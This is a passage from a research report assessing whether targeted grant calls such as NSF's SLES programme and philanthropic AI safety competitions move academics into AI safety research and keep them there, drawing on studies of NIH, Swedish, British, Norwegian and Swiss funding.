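So even if every one of them had been willing to apply to the foundation, a search would have a 43% chance of finding none of them. With 40 investigators, that chance falls to 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so finding none would be much stronger evidence that most of them had not applied. A useful search therefore needs to cover the co-investigators as well as the leaders.

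Coefficient Giving could do much better than this, because it knows whose applications it rejected and also had access to the SLES proposals. However, NSF's confidentiality rules might prevent it from comparing the two lists of applicants.

### Were the grantees new, and did they stay?

Open Philanthropy's 2017 update on the Future of Life Institute competition, published about a year and a half after the projects started, is the closest thing to a funder's review of these questions. Daniel Dewey, who supplied many of the judgements, had helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, so he was partly assessing his own work.

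Dewey thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine, about a quarter of the total, were projects that Open Philanthropy might have funded directly and thought were unlikely to have happened without the competition. It had low confidence in this judgement because it hadn't examined the projects in depth. A project can also depend on a grant without changing its leader's subject. For example, a professor who already studies anomaly detection might have needed the money to hire a student for another project on it.

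In the update, Open Philanthropy said it had become "somewhat more concerned" about relabelling, in which proposals nominally about AI safety continue work the researchers would have done anyway. It avoided naming projects, so it is impossible to tell how many it had in mind. Sceptics made the same complaint about NSF in 2022, but this competition was privately run. Academics have a reason to describe their work in the funder's terms whenever a funder offers money for a particular subject, whether or not a government agency is involved.

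Including safety specialists in the selection process did not remove the problem of relabelling. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy thought his participation had been valuable, but it still became more worried about relabelling. The philanthropies that helped fund SLES could only observe, so they had even less chance to catch relabelled proposals.

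The update also says that the institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees and 87 workshops they had organised or attended. These figures show that the grantees were active, but do not measure how many were new to safety or planned to continue. Open Philanthropy was unsure how much credit the competition deserved.

Another Coefficient Giving grantmaker was more optimistic in a comment on Mendel's post, crediting Mendel with dozens of grants and claiming that many of the recipients would not otherwise have gone into AI safety. Someone who works with Mendel would know more about these researchers than an outsider. But the comment was part of an effort to recruit more grantmakers, gave no numbers, and did not separate professors from students or independent researchers.

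Coefficient Giving says it has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and has private information about their results. The academics who won grants in 2015 are the best group for studying persistence, because those three-year grants ended around 2018 and the academics have had eight years to continue working on AI safety or return to their earlier research. Neither funder seems to have published a count of how many still work on AI safety.

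## How much does a targeted grant change what a scientist studies?

A targeted grant usually changes what a scientist studies only a little. Scientists tend to apply for targeted grants that are close to what they already study, and it takes a lot of money to persuade them to change topic even slightly. Winners do shift towards the subject of the call, but a study of applicants in Sweden found that those who lost shifted about as much as those who won.

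This evidence comes from medicine, clean energy and Swedish science and engineering, because nobody seems to have measured the same effect in AI safety. It is also recent. According to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), most science funders had long assumed that researchers would adjust their work to fit targeted grants, without knowing whether they did.

### Measuring a change of topic

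To measure how far a scientist has moved, researchers compare the text of the call with the scientist's papers from before and after it. Suppose a call uses the word "deception" twice, "supervision" once and "robot" never, and that no other words matter. Its list of counts is (2, 1, 0). A robotics professor's old paper has the counts (0, 1, 2), and a new one has (1, 2, 0). A common measure, cosine similarity, multiplies the matching counts, adds up the results and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

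Old paper: (2×0 + 1×1 + 0×2) ÷ (√5 × √5) = 0.2

New paper: (2×1 + 1×2 + 0×0) ÷ (√5 × √5) = 0.8

A score of 1 means the two texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means they have no words in common. Real measures cover thousands of words or topics and give more weight to rare ones, since two papers that both mention "deception" have more in common than two that both mention "results".

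Papers are better evidence of what scientists study than descriptions of funded projects. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares the two for health research funded by the European Union and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The funders' strategies clearly changed which projects they paid for, but had a more moderate effect on the resulting papers. SLES award abstracts would also be misleading. Vamvoudakis's, for example, would score highly partly because it repeats a sentence from the call.

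The average score of someone's papers can also hide new work. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, distinguishes specialisation, the share of a researcher's work in a topic, from experience, the amount of work in it. A professor who publishes ten papers a year on aircraft and adds two on deception is still mostly an aircraft specialist, but has as much experience of deception as a student whose only two papers are on that topic.

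A professor's work may also drift towards a call's subject for reasons unrelated to the call, so evaluators need a comparison group. They often create one by matching. For each applicant, they look for people who did not apply but had a similar field, seniority, publication record and earlier closeness to the subject. They then use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison group's change from the applicants' change. The following scores are invented:

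| Group | Average similarity before the call | Average similarity after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winners | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Rejected applicants | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Similar people who did not apply | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

A funder that looked only at its winners would report a shift of 0.15. People who did not apply shifted by 0.08, so the winners shifted by 0.07 more than they did. Rejected applicants shifted by 0.14, only 0.01 less than the winners. In this example, most of the winners' shift also occurred among people who never got a grant.

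Difference-in-differences assumes that the groups would have changed by the same amount if they had been treated alike. That assumption is wrong if the applicants had already decided to change subject and applied for that reason. Evaluators can check whether the groups were moving in parallel before the call, but they will not see a decision that has not yet led to a paper.

### The price of a small move

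In its ordinary grant competitions, NIH, the US government's main funder of medical research, lets scientists propose almost anything within its broad mission. It also issues targeted calls, known as requests for applications, which set aside money for particular subjects. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies.

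He matched potential applicants with calls to form 20.2 million pairs, and recorded whether the scientist in each pair had applied to the call. About 1 in 1,800 pairs resulted in an application, or roughly 11,000 applications in total. To measure how close each call was to a scientist's earlier papers, he used an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine developed to suggest related articles. The algorithm estimates how likely a reader of one document is to be interested in another, and gives a high score when both documents make heavy use of the same rare topics.

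Scientists' similarity to the call affected whether they applied much more than money did. In the versions of Myers's model that put both on the same scale, one extra standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of similarity raised the chance of applying by 12 to 24 in 10,000, while one extra standard deviation of money raised it by only 2 to 5. The effect of similarity was concentrated among the scientists closest to the call. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

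Myers estimated that scientists would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their earlier work. Expected funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of getting it, so a $500,000 grant with a 10% chance of success is worth $50,000 in expectation. A funder could quadruple this by raising the grant to $2 million or the success rate to 40%.

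One standard deviation is a fairly small change in topic. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys. An easy next project would be to test a vaccine against dengue, a related disease, in the same kind of monkey. A project one standard deviation further away would be to test a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, still in rhesus monkeys, which most people outside the field would hardly call a change of subject.

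The fourfold estimate has sometimes appeared with a dollar figure. The Marginal Revolution post *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduced the abstract of a draft, which put the cost at an extra $1 million a year. The published paper's abstract refers only to "a substantial amount of funding", so the draft's figure is best not used.

After allowing for research area and year, Myers found that NIH awards from targeted calls were about 8% larger than ordinary ones, not four times as large. Among awards to the same scientist, the difference was 12% to 22%. This is consistent with his finding about who applies, since people who already work on a subject need little compensation for continuing.

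Scientists have good reasons to stay in their field. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical laboratory equipment often cost more than $100,000. Scientists also build up specialised knowledge and have preferences about what they study. In nearly a million biomedical publications, Alnor found that teams with more experience of a paper's topic were more likely to produce one of the most cited papers. This is a correlation, but a professor who cares about citations could reasonably see it as a reason not to start again in a new field.

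The fourfold figure may overstate the cost of distance alone. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas in which the agency had no active grants. Scientists might have neglected some of these areas because they seemed dull or unlikely to produce results, in which case part of the extra money would have to make up for that. Congress may lower the estimate by asking for research on diseases that many scientists already want to study.

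The calls are also broader than they might appear. After the Zika outbreak, Congress asked for research on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call that also covered many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria. A call this broad lets more scientists apply without changing their research much.

Targeted calls might still be good value even if they do not change what anyone studies. Myers concluded that their extra cost "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists apply for them. However, new investigators made up a slightly smaller share of applicants to these calls, 19.5% compared with 25.9% in the ordinary competitions he examined. NIH defines new investigators as people who are new to its major grants, so the figures are weak evidence of whether applicants were new to the subject.

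### Calls that set out to attract newcomers

A funder can try to recruit scientists whose work is further from the grant's subject. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared the papers of scientists who received clean energy grants from the US Department of Energy and NSF with those of a matched group of similar scientists. After the award, the funded scientists' research shifted more toward the grant's subject than the matched scientists' research did.

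The shift was largest under the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), part of the Department of Energy, which explicitly tries to bring new scientists into clean energy. General calls, such as those from NSF's traditional directorates, led to a smaller shift. Popp and colleagues take this as a sign that agencies can attract new researchers to a subject.

These results are more encouraging for supporters of agency calls than Myers's, but the two do not conflict. Myers found that most scientists are unlikely to apply when a call's subject is far from their own work. In the energy study, scientists who won grants moved closer to the subject, and they moved more when the agency was looking for newcomers. The study's abstract gives only the direction of these differences, so we cannot tell from it whether the ARPA-E winners moved far or only farther than other winners.

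ARPA-E's winners may also have started with work less similar to its calls, which would have let them shift further. Suppose an energy specialist starts with a similarity of 0.7 to the call and a newcomer starts with 0.2. The specialist can move by 0.3 at most, while the newcomer can move by up to 0.8. An agency that picks more newcomers could therefore record a larger average shift even if it did nothing else differently. The result may come from ARPA-E's choice of winners as much as from the wording of its calls or how it managed its grants, though picking newcomers is a good way to succeed for a funder that wants new people.

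The Sloan Foundation, which funded Popp and his colleague Daniel Acuna to investigate these questions, pointed out that a new priority can attract both established and early-career researchers. Established researchers who switch to it speed up progress there but leave their previous work. Early-career researchers might enter without abandoning anything. Comparing papers from before and after a grant works only for people who had already published, so it will miss doctoral students who start their careers on one.

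Popp and colleagues compared funded scientists, who had chosen to apply, with matched scientists who may never have considered applying, rather than with rejected applicants. Some of the difference could therefore reflect the applicants' existing plans, or what they learned while preparing their proposals, rather than the grant.

### Winning and applying

Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, could separate the effect of winning a grant from the effect of applying for one because the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research gave them its full list of applicants. The foundation is an independent non-profit that publishes two or three targeted calls a year. The data covered 21 calls from 2011 to 2018, on subjects including cybersecurity, energy materials and infection biology. Of the 1,234 applications, 152 (12.3%) won grants.

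To find people who could have applied but didn't, Mancuso and Broström searched for scientists in Sweden who were publishing in the same fields around the time of each call. This produced about 155,000 scientist-call pairs. They matched applicants with non-applicants on characteristics such as seniority, gender, number of publications and the similarity of their work to the call in each of the previous five years. To measure similarity, they compared the text of the call with the titles and abstracts of papers each scientist published from five years before it to five years after, using a method that groups words that tend to appear together into 200 topics.

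| Comparison | Extra shift towards the call (standard deviations) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants compared with non-applicants | 0.123 | 0.02 |
| Rejected applicants compared with non-applicants | 0.116 | 0.02 |
| Winners compared with rejected applicants | −0.016 | 0.03 |

Judging by the standard errors, the first two shifts are too large to be plausible as chance, while the third is indistinguishable from zero, with a rough 95% range of −0.07 to 0.04. Any positive effect of winning on topic over these five years was therefore probably no more than about a third of the shift that rejected applicants made without the money.

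Even the shift among applicants is small. If similarity follows a bell curve, an extra 0.12 standard deviations would move a scientist from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The shift is an average, so it could include a few people who changed subject completely and many who didn't change at all.

Mancuso and Broström think applying probably caused the shift, because preparing a proposal gives people new ideas and contacts, and they can then look for money elsewhere. They found no sign that applicants' research had been shifting differently from non-applicants' before the calls. Their results were similar when they chose the comparison group by journal instead of by field.

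But the applicants might have been planning to move anyway. A scientist who has become interested in cybersecurity will notice a cybersecurity call and apply, and will probably write about the subject later even if the application fails. Matching on old papers does not remove this problem. The published version of the study, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026), reports the same pattern but explicitly does not claim to have "definitively disentangled" the effect of the call from the choice to apply.

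Another of their comparisons gives a weak hint that writing a proposal changes what people study. If it does, those who write more careful proposals should change more. Applicants rejected after outside review shifted by 0.141 standard deviations, compared with 0.118 for those the foundation rejected at the first screening. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is smaller than the standard error of either estimate. It could also arise if the more committed applicants wrote better proposals and had firmer plans to change topic.

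The small effect of winning is harder to explain. Mancuso and Broström suggest that the foundation's contracts may not have held winners closely to the call, or that the foundation may have favoured projects already under way, which could have led winners to turn to something else some time after the award. They compare targeted grants to prizes, which reward people who are well placed to do a certain kind of work and encourage others to compete.

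They also considered whether winners had published extra papers on the subject but even more on other subjects, which would have hidden the change in their average. Winners published an estimated 0.88 more papers than rejected applicants, which was not a significant difference. But the standard error was 1.47, so winners could have published several more papers, and this explanation remains possible.

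Seniority also seemed to matter. Junior male winners tended to move away from the call's subject compared with rejected applicants, while senior winners showed no clear shift. The result for junior men was only weakly significant and came from a model with many comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. Senior winners are more like established professors, and their result gives no reason to expect that a grant would move such professors further.

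Myers reached a different conclusion about winners in medicine. Winners usually have better proposals than losers, so comparing them directly would be misleading. He therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects who wins but, ideally, has no other connection with what applicants do next. His variable measured how far an application was from being funded. Among targeted applications, an increase of one standard deviation in this distance lowered the chance of winning by 17 to 21 percentage points.

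He then estimated how winning affected the similarity between the call and the scientist's papers in each of the next five years. According to Mancuso and Broström's summary, winners moved closer to the call than unsuccessful applicants did. They say in one place that this effect declined after a few years, and in another that it had disappeared after five.

The two findings may be compatible. If a grant changes what people publish for two or three years and the effect then disappears, a five-year average could make the effect look very small. Mancuso and Broström also smoothed their scores over three-year periods, which would blur a short-lived effect further. But the studies differ in country, subject, funder and measure of similarity, and any of these could explain the different results. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* also examines whether scientists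 go back to their old topics, using Norwegian and Swiss grant holders.

The Swedish results make the energy results harder to interpret. In Sweden, even rejected applicants shifted their research closer to the call's topic than matched non-applicants did. If the same is true in clean energy, rejected applicants there would also have made some or all of the shift that Popp and colleagues found.

### What carries over to AI safety

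The finding most likely to carry over is that people apply to calls close to their existing work. SLES fits this well, since its call was written in terms of guarantees and specifications, and its awards went mostly to people in control, robotics and related fields. Larks predicted in 2022 that this would happen with an NSF programme, and Myers's results suggest that it usually happens with targeted calls, whoever the reviewers are.

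The money needed to get a scientist to switch topics may be different in AI safety. A machine learning professor who switches from medical images to language models can often keep the same computers, programming tools and statistical methods, while a biologist may need a new laboratory, so the switch should be less expensive. But expertise and reputation are still hard to transfer. Someone who has spent 20 years proving theorems about aircraft controllers would have a lot to learn before studying deception in chatbots, and that would almost certainly be a much bigger change than going from one monkey vaccine to another.

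ARPA-E's results give some support to the Alignment Project's practice of writing questions for particular disciplines, which brings the topic closer to researchers' existing work instead of paying them to move further from it. SLES was more specific than a general NSF call but had no special provision for newcomers, so ARPA-E's results would suggest that it caused a smaller shift in what researchers study.

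The Swedish results matter most for deciding whether to count rejected applicants when judging a call's effect. If they change their research as much as winners do, the grants themselves redirected almost nobody. The call could still have achieved a good deal if it caused both groups to change, mostly among people it did not fund. Rejected applications made up about 88% of the total in Sweden and more than 92% at the Alignment Project.

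The effect of creating a grant call could be very different from the effect of funding one more applicant. A philanthropist deciding whether to help create a call should ask what would happen without it, while an agency deciding whether to fund one more applicant should ask what that person would do if rejected.

Some of the Alignment Project's 740 or more unsuccessful applications probably did not change anyone's research. Most of the unsuccessful applicants wrote about 1,200 words, which is unlikely to produce many new ideas or collaborations. Public interest in AI was also growing quickly, so a study would need to compare these applicants with similar academics over the same years. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the call from the interest that led them to apply.

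Evaluators would also have to choose which text to compare papers with. Using the SLES call would measure AI safety in the broad sense. A control theorist's papers would score highly both before and after the grant, and someone who turned to studying deception in language models might appear to have moved away from the subject. Using the Alignment Project's research agenda would measure something nearer the narrow sense, and the person who turned to studying deception would appear to have moved closer.

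SLES is also small. With about 1,200 applications, Mancuso and Broström's standard error was 0.02. If the error grows in the usual way as a sample shrinks, a similar comparison with 40 SLES investigators would have a standard error of about:

0.02 × √(1,200 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.11

A shift as small as the Swedish one would be impossible to distinguish from chance, but a shift of half a standard deviation or more would probably be detectable. Supporters of these calls hope for changes at least that large.

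These studies cannot show whether a government agency's name on a call attracts more researchers than a foundation's would, or whether the researchers it attracts change their topics more, because none compared the same grant offered under both names. NIH, the Department of Energy and NSF are government agencies and the Swedish funder is a foundation, but their calls differed in far more than the type of funder. The Swedish results do show that established academics will apply to a foundation's targeted calls in large numbers.

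## Do scientists return to their old topics when a targeted grant ends?

Scientists mostly return to their old topics, although many may never have moved far from them. In Britain, papers from targeted grants differed more from the researchers' earlier work than papers from open grants, which let researchers choose their own subjects. Most of that difference had disappeared in the same researchers' later papers, which fits Myers's finding that the effect of American medical grants faded. A comparison of Norwegian and Swiss programmes found no clear sign that targeted grants had moved researchers to new topics more than open grants had.

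### Two British research councils

*Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) compared holders of the two kinds of grant in physics, engineering and bioscience. Madsen's doctoral dissertation, *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?* (2021), includes an earlier version of the study with full figures, which may differ slightly from the published ones.

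The sample contained 10,475 grants, 900 of them targeted. One council had labelled its grants as targeted or open. The other had a list of strategic priorities, such as combating antimicrobial resistance, and Madsen and Nielsen counted a grant as targeted if it addressed one of them. But the second council judged every proposal by the same criteria, one of which was relevance to a priority. Some of the "targeted" grants were therefore not very different from open ones, which would make any effect of targeting look smaller.

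Madsen and Nielsen identified what each researcher studied using a map of science built by Leiden University, in which an algorithm had grouped 20 million papers with similar citation links into 868 topics. They sorted each researcher's papers into three sets: those published before the grant, those the researcher had reported as results of the grant, and other papers published after it ended. They then calculated what share of each set belonged to each topic and compared the sets using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two sets have the same mix of topics.

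| Sets of papers compared | Targeted grants, average | Open grants, average | Difference between matched researchers (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the grant and from the grant | 0.57 | 0.66 | −0.084 (−0.111 to −0.058) |
| Before the grant and after it | 0.74 | 0.75 | −0.021 (−0.041 to −0.002) |
| From the grant and after it | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.037 (−0.063 to −0.012) |

The last column covers 5,184 grants, after matching on discipline, length of career, earlier publications and citations, and the size, type and source of the grant. The shift during the grant was 0.084, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, and only a quarter of that shift (0.021) remained after the grant ended. Madsen and Nielsen ran 72 versions of the analysis, changing the model, the matching method and the minimum number of papers. Across these versions, the shift during the grant averaged 0.054,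 and many of the differences after the grant were close to zero.

That remaining quarter of the average shift could mean that a quarter of the people stayed with the new topic, or that everyone kept a little of it. It therefore may not equal the persistence share in the estimate of lasting entrants, which the pessimistic example set at 0.3.

The share of grants with the largest shifts gives a better idea of how many researchers changed topic. In the unmatched sample, 33.2% of targeted grants were in the quarter with the largest shifts between earlier papers and grant papers, compared with 24.2% of open grants. Comparing papers from before and after the grant gives 27.7% and 24.8%. The gap fell from 9 percentage points to about 3, or roughly 26 of the 900 targeted grants. This suggests that a few researchers made a lasting change, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

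These scores measure how far researchers moved from their old work, not whether they moved towards the funder's subject. Someone who left fluid dynamics for a topic unrelated to the funder's subject would still count as having moved far. Madsen and Nielsen also had no comparison group of unfunded researchers, so they could estimate the effect of having a targeted grant rather than an open one, but not the effect of having a grant at all.

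### Did the researchers ever leave?

The word "return" suggests that a researcher left the old topic, worked on the new one and came back. The British data don't show whether researchers left their old topics, because the middle set contains only papers from the grant.

Suppose a professor who has always worked on aircraft control wins a grant to study deception in language models. She publishes 20 papers during the grant. Four come from the grant, two on deception and two on aircraft control, and the other 16 are on aircraft control. The similarity to her earlier work is 0.71 for the four grant papers and 0.99 for all 20 together. If she publishes only on aircraft control afterwards, the British method would show a clear shift and a complete return, although at least 90% of her papers were on aircraft control throughout.

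The results for open grants suggest that something like this happened. Researchers with open grants had proposed their own subjects, yet their grant papers were also less similar to their earlier work (0.66) than their later papers were (0.75). A single project usually covers fewer topics than several years of someone's work. Madsen reports that papers from both kinds of grant scored roughly a third lower than the papers before them on a measure of topic variety. Part of the apparent return therefore comes from comparing a narrow project with a broad body of work. This can't explain why the shift was larger for targeted grants, unless their projects were more specialised in some way the measure missed.

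Researchers also decide which papers to report as results of a grant. Someone with a targeted grant has a reason to report the papers that best fit its subject, which would exaggerate the shift toward that subject.

### Norway and Switzerland

The London-based Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how research works and how funders support it, avoided this problem by examining everything the grant holders published. Its project used data from the Swiss National Science Foundation, the Research Council of Norway and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish foundation with corporate interests. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, by Brady, Traag and colleagues, describes a collection of 100 targeted programmes with more than 10,000 grants and 70 open programmes with more than 80,000.

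The team again used citations to assign papers to topics, but divided science much more finely. RoRI's *Research funding landscape analysis* mentions more than 4,000 topics. The researchers estimated how likely each principal investigator was to publish on each topic before and after the grant. Because there are far fewer papers than topics, most of the counts are zero, and one stray paper can look like a change of direction. The team therefore used a statistical method that keeps the estimated changes small unless there is enough data to support a large one. They then compared changes under targeted programmes with changes under open ones, because researchers' interests also drift without targeted funding.

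RoRI found no clear evidence in either country that targeted funding caused larger or more abrupt changes of topic. Researchers changed focus gradually, and by similar amounts under both kinds of funding. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the researchers' work as a whole shifted focus much less. This would make sense if many targeted grants paid for side projects, as in the example of the aircraft professor.

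Brady and colleagues' early results, prepared for a conference in June 2025, suggested "a close alignment" between targeted funding and what researchers published. That is compatible with the later finding, since papers will closely match a grant call if the winners were already working on its subject.

RoRI's summary gives no effect sizes for Norway or Switzerland, so it is unclear whether the data rule out a small shift or fail to detect one. It also gives no results for the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the only private foundation of the three funders and so the closest to a philanthropist.

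Science|Business, a news outlet that covers research policy, reported that targeted calls don't change what scientists study in the longer term. RoRI was more careful, saying that its findings do not suggest targeted funding is ineffective, that results may vary between programmes, and that publications don't capture some effects, such as patents and contracts.

The three funders were partners in the project, but none seems to have published a response. On 20 March 2026, about a month after the summary's date in RoRI's *Projects*, the Swiss government commissioned three more targeted programmes. SNSF's *Three new National Research Programmes* (2026) lists their subjects as adolescents' mental health, digital resilience and deglobalisation. The government chose these subjects, so the decision is weak evidence of what the Swiss funder thought of RoRI's findings.

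The Swiss programmes also have a different aim from that of supporters of AI safety calls. SNSF's *National Research Programmes (NRPs)* describes coordinated projects that try to solve a national problem, followed by a synthesis of the results. Such a programme can succeed even if every researcher then returns to their old topic.

### Why might researchers go back?

There are at least four explanations, and they predict different things about what researchers publish.

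| Explanation | Papers from the grant | Other papers during the grant | Papers afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The money stops | New topic | Fewer on the old topic | Old topic, unless more money arrives |
| Expertise and equipment pull researchers back | New topic | Fewer on the old topic | Old topic, even if more money is available |
| The grant paid for a side project | New topic | As many as before on the old topic | Old topic |
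| Researchers relabelled old work | Old topic | Old topic | Old topic |

The first explanation is that the obligations to the funder and the extra resources for the project end with the grant. Mancuso and Broström identify these as two ways a grant could move a winner towards a call's subject.

Researchers might return to their old topics even if they had enough money to continue with the new one, because their expertise is in the old topics. Alnor found that experienced teams were more likely to write highly cited papers, and suggests that temporary moves away from familiar areas could lead to less influential research. Researchers whose papers on a new subject attracted little attention would have a reason to go back.

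In Britain, targeted grantees' papers from their grants were less close to their earlier research than those of open grantees, which suggests that not all targeted grantees were relabelling old work. Some could still have been, and Madsen cites interviews in which researchers described tailoring proposals to funders' priorities. In a separate analysis of about 65,000 British and Danish grants, he found that research from targeted schemes overlapped with research from open ones. Relabelling would produce this overlap, but so would open grantees choosing the same fashionable subjects.

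RoRI's evidence fits the third and fourth explanations better than the first two, because the researchers' work as a whole changed so little. The grant papers had a distinctive focus, which suggests side projects rather than relabelling. But authors choose which grants to acknowledge, just as the British researchers chose which papers to report, so selective reporting could make relabelled work look like a side project.

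Neither study can distinguish between the first two explanations, because both predict a return to the old topic when the grant ends. A better test would compare researchers who won further money for the new topic with those who narrowly missed it. If only those who missed it went back, money was probably the reason, whereas expertise or equipment would be more likely if both groups did.

Some changes of direction have little to do with what a funder wants. RoRI's *Why researchers change direction* draws on 21 interviews with biomedical researchers about changes between funding and publication. Science is unpredictable, and a project may end up somewhere neither the researcher nor the funder intended.

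### When might a new topic last?

A growing field could keep researchers because it offers new jobs, collaborators and funders. Madsen and Nielsen cite earlier research in which the popularity of topics seemed to follow government priorities and historical events, which suggests that researchers respond to such changes. But nobody seems to have tested whether people with targeted grants stay longer in growing fields.

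Repeated calls might also help, especially for researchers who depend on one funder. In Danish data for 2004 to 2016, Madsen and Kaare Aagaard found that 77% of grantees outside the 100 best funded had money from only one of the funders they studied. If that funder lost interest in a subject, many would have to find new funding or a new subject. Madsen also found that the best-funded researchers mostly worked on well-funded topics. This might mean that continued funding keeps people on a topic, but he couldn't tell whether these researchers had moved to well-funded topics or had drawn the funding to their own.

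Students may not keep working on a grant's topic after the grant ends. It may tie them to the topic for their whole doctorate, but Madsen and Nielsen cite evidence that researchers are especially likely to change focus when they move from a PhD to a postdoctoral job, which is often soon after the grant ends. The British and RoRI studies followed only principal investigators, so they would have missed most of what students did later, whether they stayed with the topic or left it.

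New collaborators may also give scientists a reason to stay in a field after a targeted grant ends. Mancuso and Broström describe a French study by Carayol and Lanoë (2017) in which scientists with targeted grants broadened their co-author networks more than scientists with open grants did. This result doesn't show how long the scientists kept to the topic.

### Is AI research too different?

AI research has grown so quickly since 2023 that these studies may be a poor guide to how many winners of AI safety grants will stay in the field. The British engineering grants, for example, date from before 2012. A biologist whose grant ends can usually go back to the same organism and laboratory, but general language models may have replaced the specialised translation software a computer scientist spent years on, leaving much less to go back to. Philanthropists have also greatly increased their spending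 on AI safety, so a winner who wants to continue has more places to apply for money.

But these changes can also draw researchers away from safety. A professor who used a grant to learn how language models work could next try to make them more capable, or join a company that builds them. Rapid growth makes it easier to leave an old topic, but it also creates many new topics that compete with safety. There is no good evidence yet about which effect is larger.

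The growth of AI safety also makes it harder to credit a grant when researchers stay, because many similar researchers may have moved into the field without one. RoRI's comparison with open programmes was meant to account for this general drift, and such a comparison matters even more in a field changing this fast.

The methods would need to change too. The Leiden map covered papers from 2000 to 2017 and divided all of science into 868 topics. A map like that would probably show a move from aircraft control to language models, but it might not show a move from making language models more accurate to testing whether they deceive people, because both kinds of paper could fall under the same topic. Even RoRI's 4,000 topics may be too broad to separate them, so evaluators would probably have to read the papers.

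## What have the NSF winners worked on since, and what can fund them next?

Several of the 2023 SLES winners have published research on large language models, but the clearest examples are winners who had started this work by the time NSF announced their grants. It is too early to know whether winners will stay with their new topics after their grants end, because the first grants are only now expiring.

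NSF has archived SLES. Its closest replacement in the United States is AI Forge, which NSF set up with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). AI Forge pays for one-year projects with a national security purpose, and no philanthropic partner appears among its sponsors.

### When the evidence will arrive

NSF announced the first awards on 31 October 2023. Without an extension, a three-year grant that began that autumn ends in late 2026, and a four-year grant ends in late 2027. The principal investigator must write a short outcomes report for the public within 120 days after the grant ends, so the report for a grant that ended on 30 September 2026 would be due by 28 January 2027.

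The table assumes that every grant started in the autumn of its award year and had no extension.

| Grant | Ends | Outcomes report due | Three years of later papers available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three years, awarded 2023 | Late 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2029 |
| Four years, awarded 2023 | Late 2027 | Early 2028 | Late 2030 |
| Three years, awarded 2024 | Late 2027 | Early 2028 | Late 2030 |
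| Four years, awarded 2024 | Late 2028 | Early 2029 | Late 2031 |

Almost everything the winners have published so far therefore shows what they did during the grant. Even papers from 2027 will be hard to interpret, since many will report work that the grant paid for. The outcomes reports should show what each project achieved, but investigators write them so soon after the grant ends that they will provide little evidence of whether the winners stay in AI safety research.

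Some grants will probably end later than the table suggests. FindGrants lists an award of up to $400,000 for the Nebraska and Augusta project on autonomous vehicles, with an end date of 31 July 2027. The smaller Foundation projects could last at most three years, so if this was one of them, it should have ended by about autumn 2026. A late start, an extension or a transfer to another university could explain the difference.

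In 2025 NSF terminated more than a thousand grants, many of them connected with diversity or misinformation. The Nebraska and Augusta project might have been at risk because its abstract includes a promise to give priority to students from underrepresented minorities, but the same record still shows an end date in 2027. This is weak evidence that the grant survived, since a third-party listing can be out of date. There seems to be no public report that NSF terminated any SLES award, but only NSF's own records could confirm the status of them all.

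### The investigators' meeting of February 2025

Sixteen months after the first announcement, SLES investigators met at the University of Pennsylvania to present their results. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists about 80 people, including all eight investigators known or believed to lead SLES projects. Each of the 11 projects from 2023 had at least one of its universities represented. Attendance isn't strong evidence of commitment, since NSF had told applicants to budget for an annual meeting.

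According to the workshop report, most of the SLES investigators came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (machines in which software controls physical equipment). The organisers wanted other perspectives, so they also invited many researchers in machine learning theory and natural language processing. Most of the winners had presumably not become experts on language models by then, or the organisers would not have needed to invite these researchers.

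The meeting's agenda had moved further than the winners' research. One of its four working groups discussed attacks on language models and AI agents, a subject close to the research on adversaries that NSF had excluded from SLES. The workshop report raises the question of how to defend long-horizon reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company had released a month earlier. A control engineer who came to present a poster about robots could have spent part of the day discussing how people bypass a chatbot's safeguards.

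The winners met researchers they might never have worked with otherwise, and the invited guests learned about SLES. A programme might redirect people through such meetings without changing what their grants pay for, but nobody seems to have followed up the participants to see whether they started new projects together.

The workshop report also argues that companies give safety low priority because it is hard to make money from, and that the subject therefore suits academics with government funding. The participants had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it suggests that they expected to seek their next grants from the government.

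### Five projects

#### Sharon Li at Wisconsin

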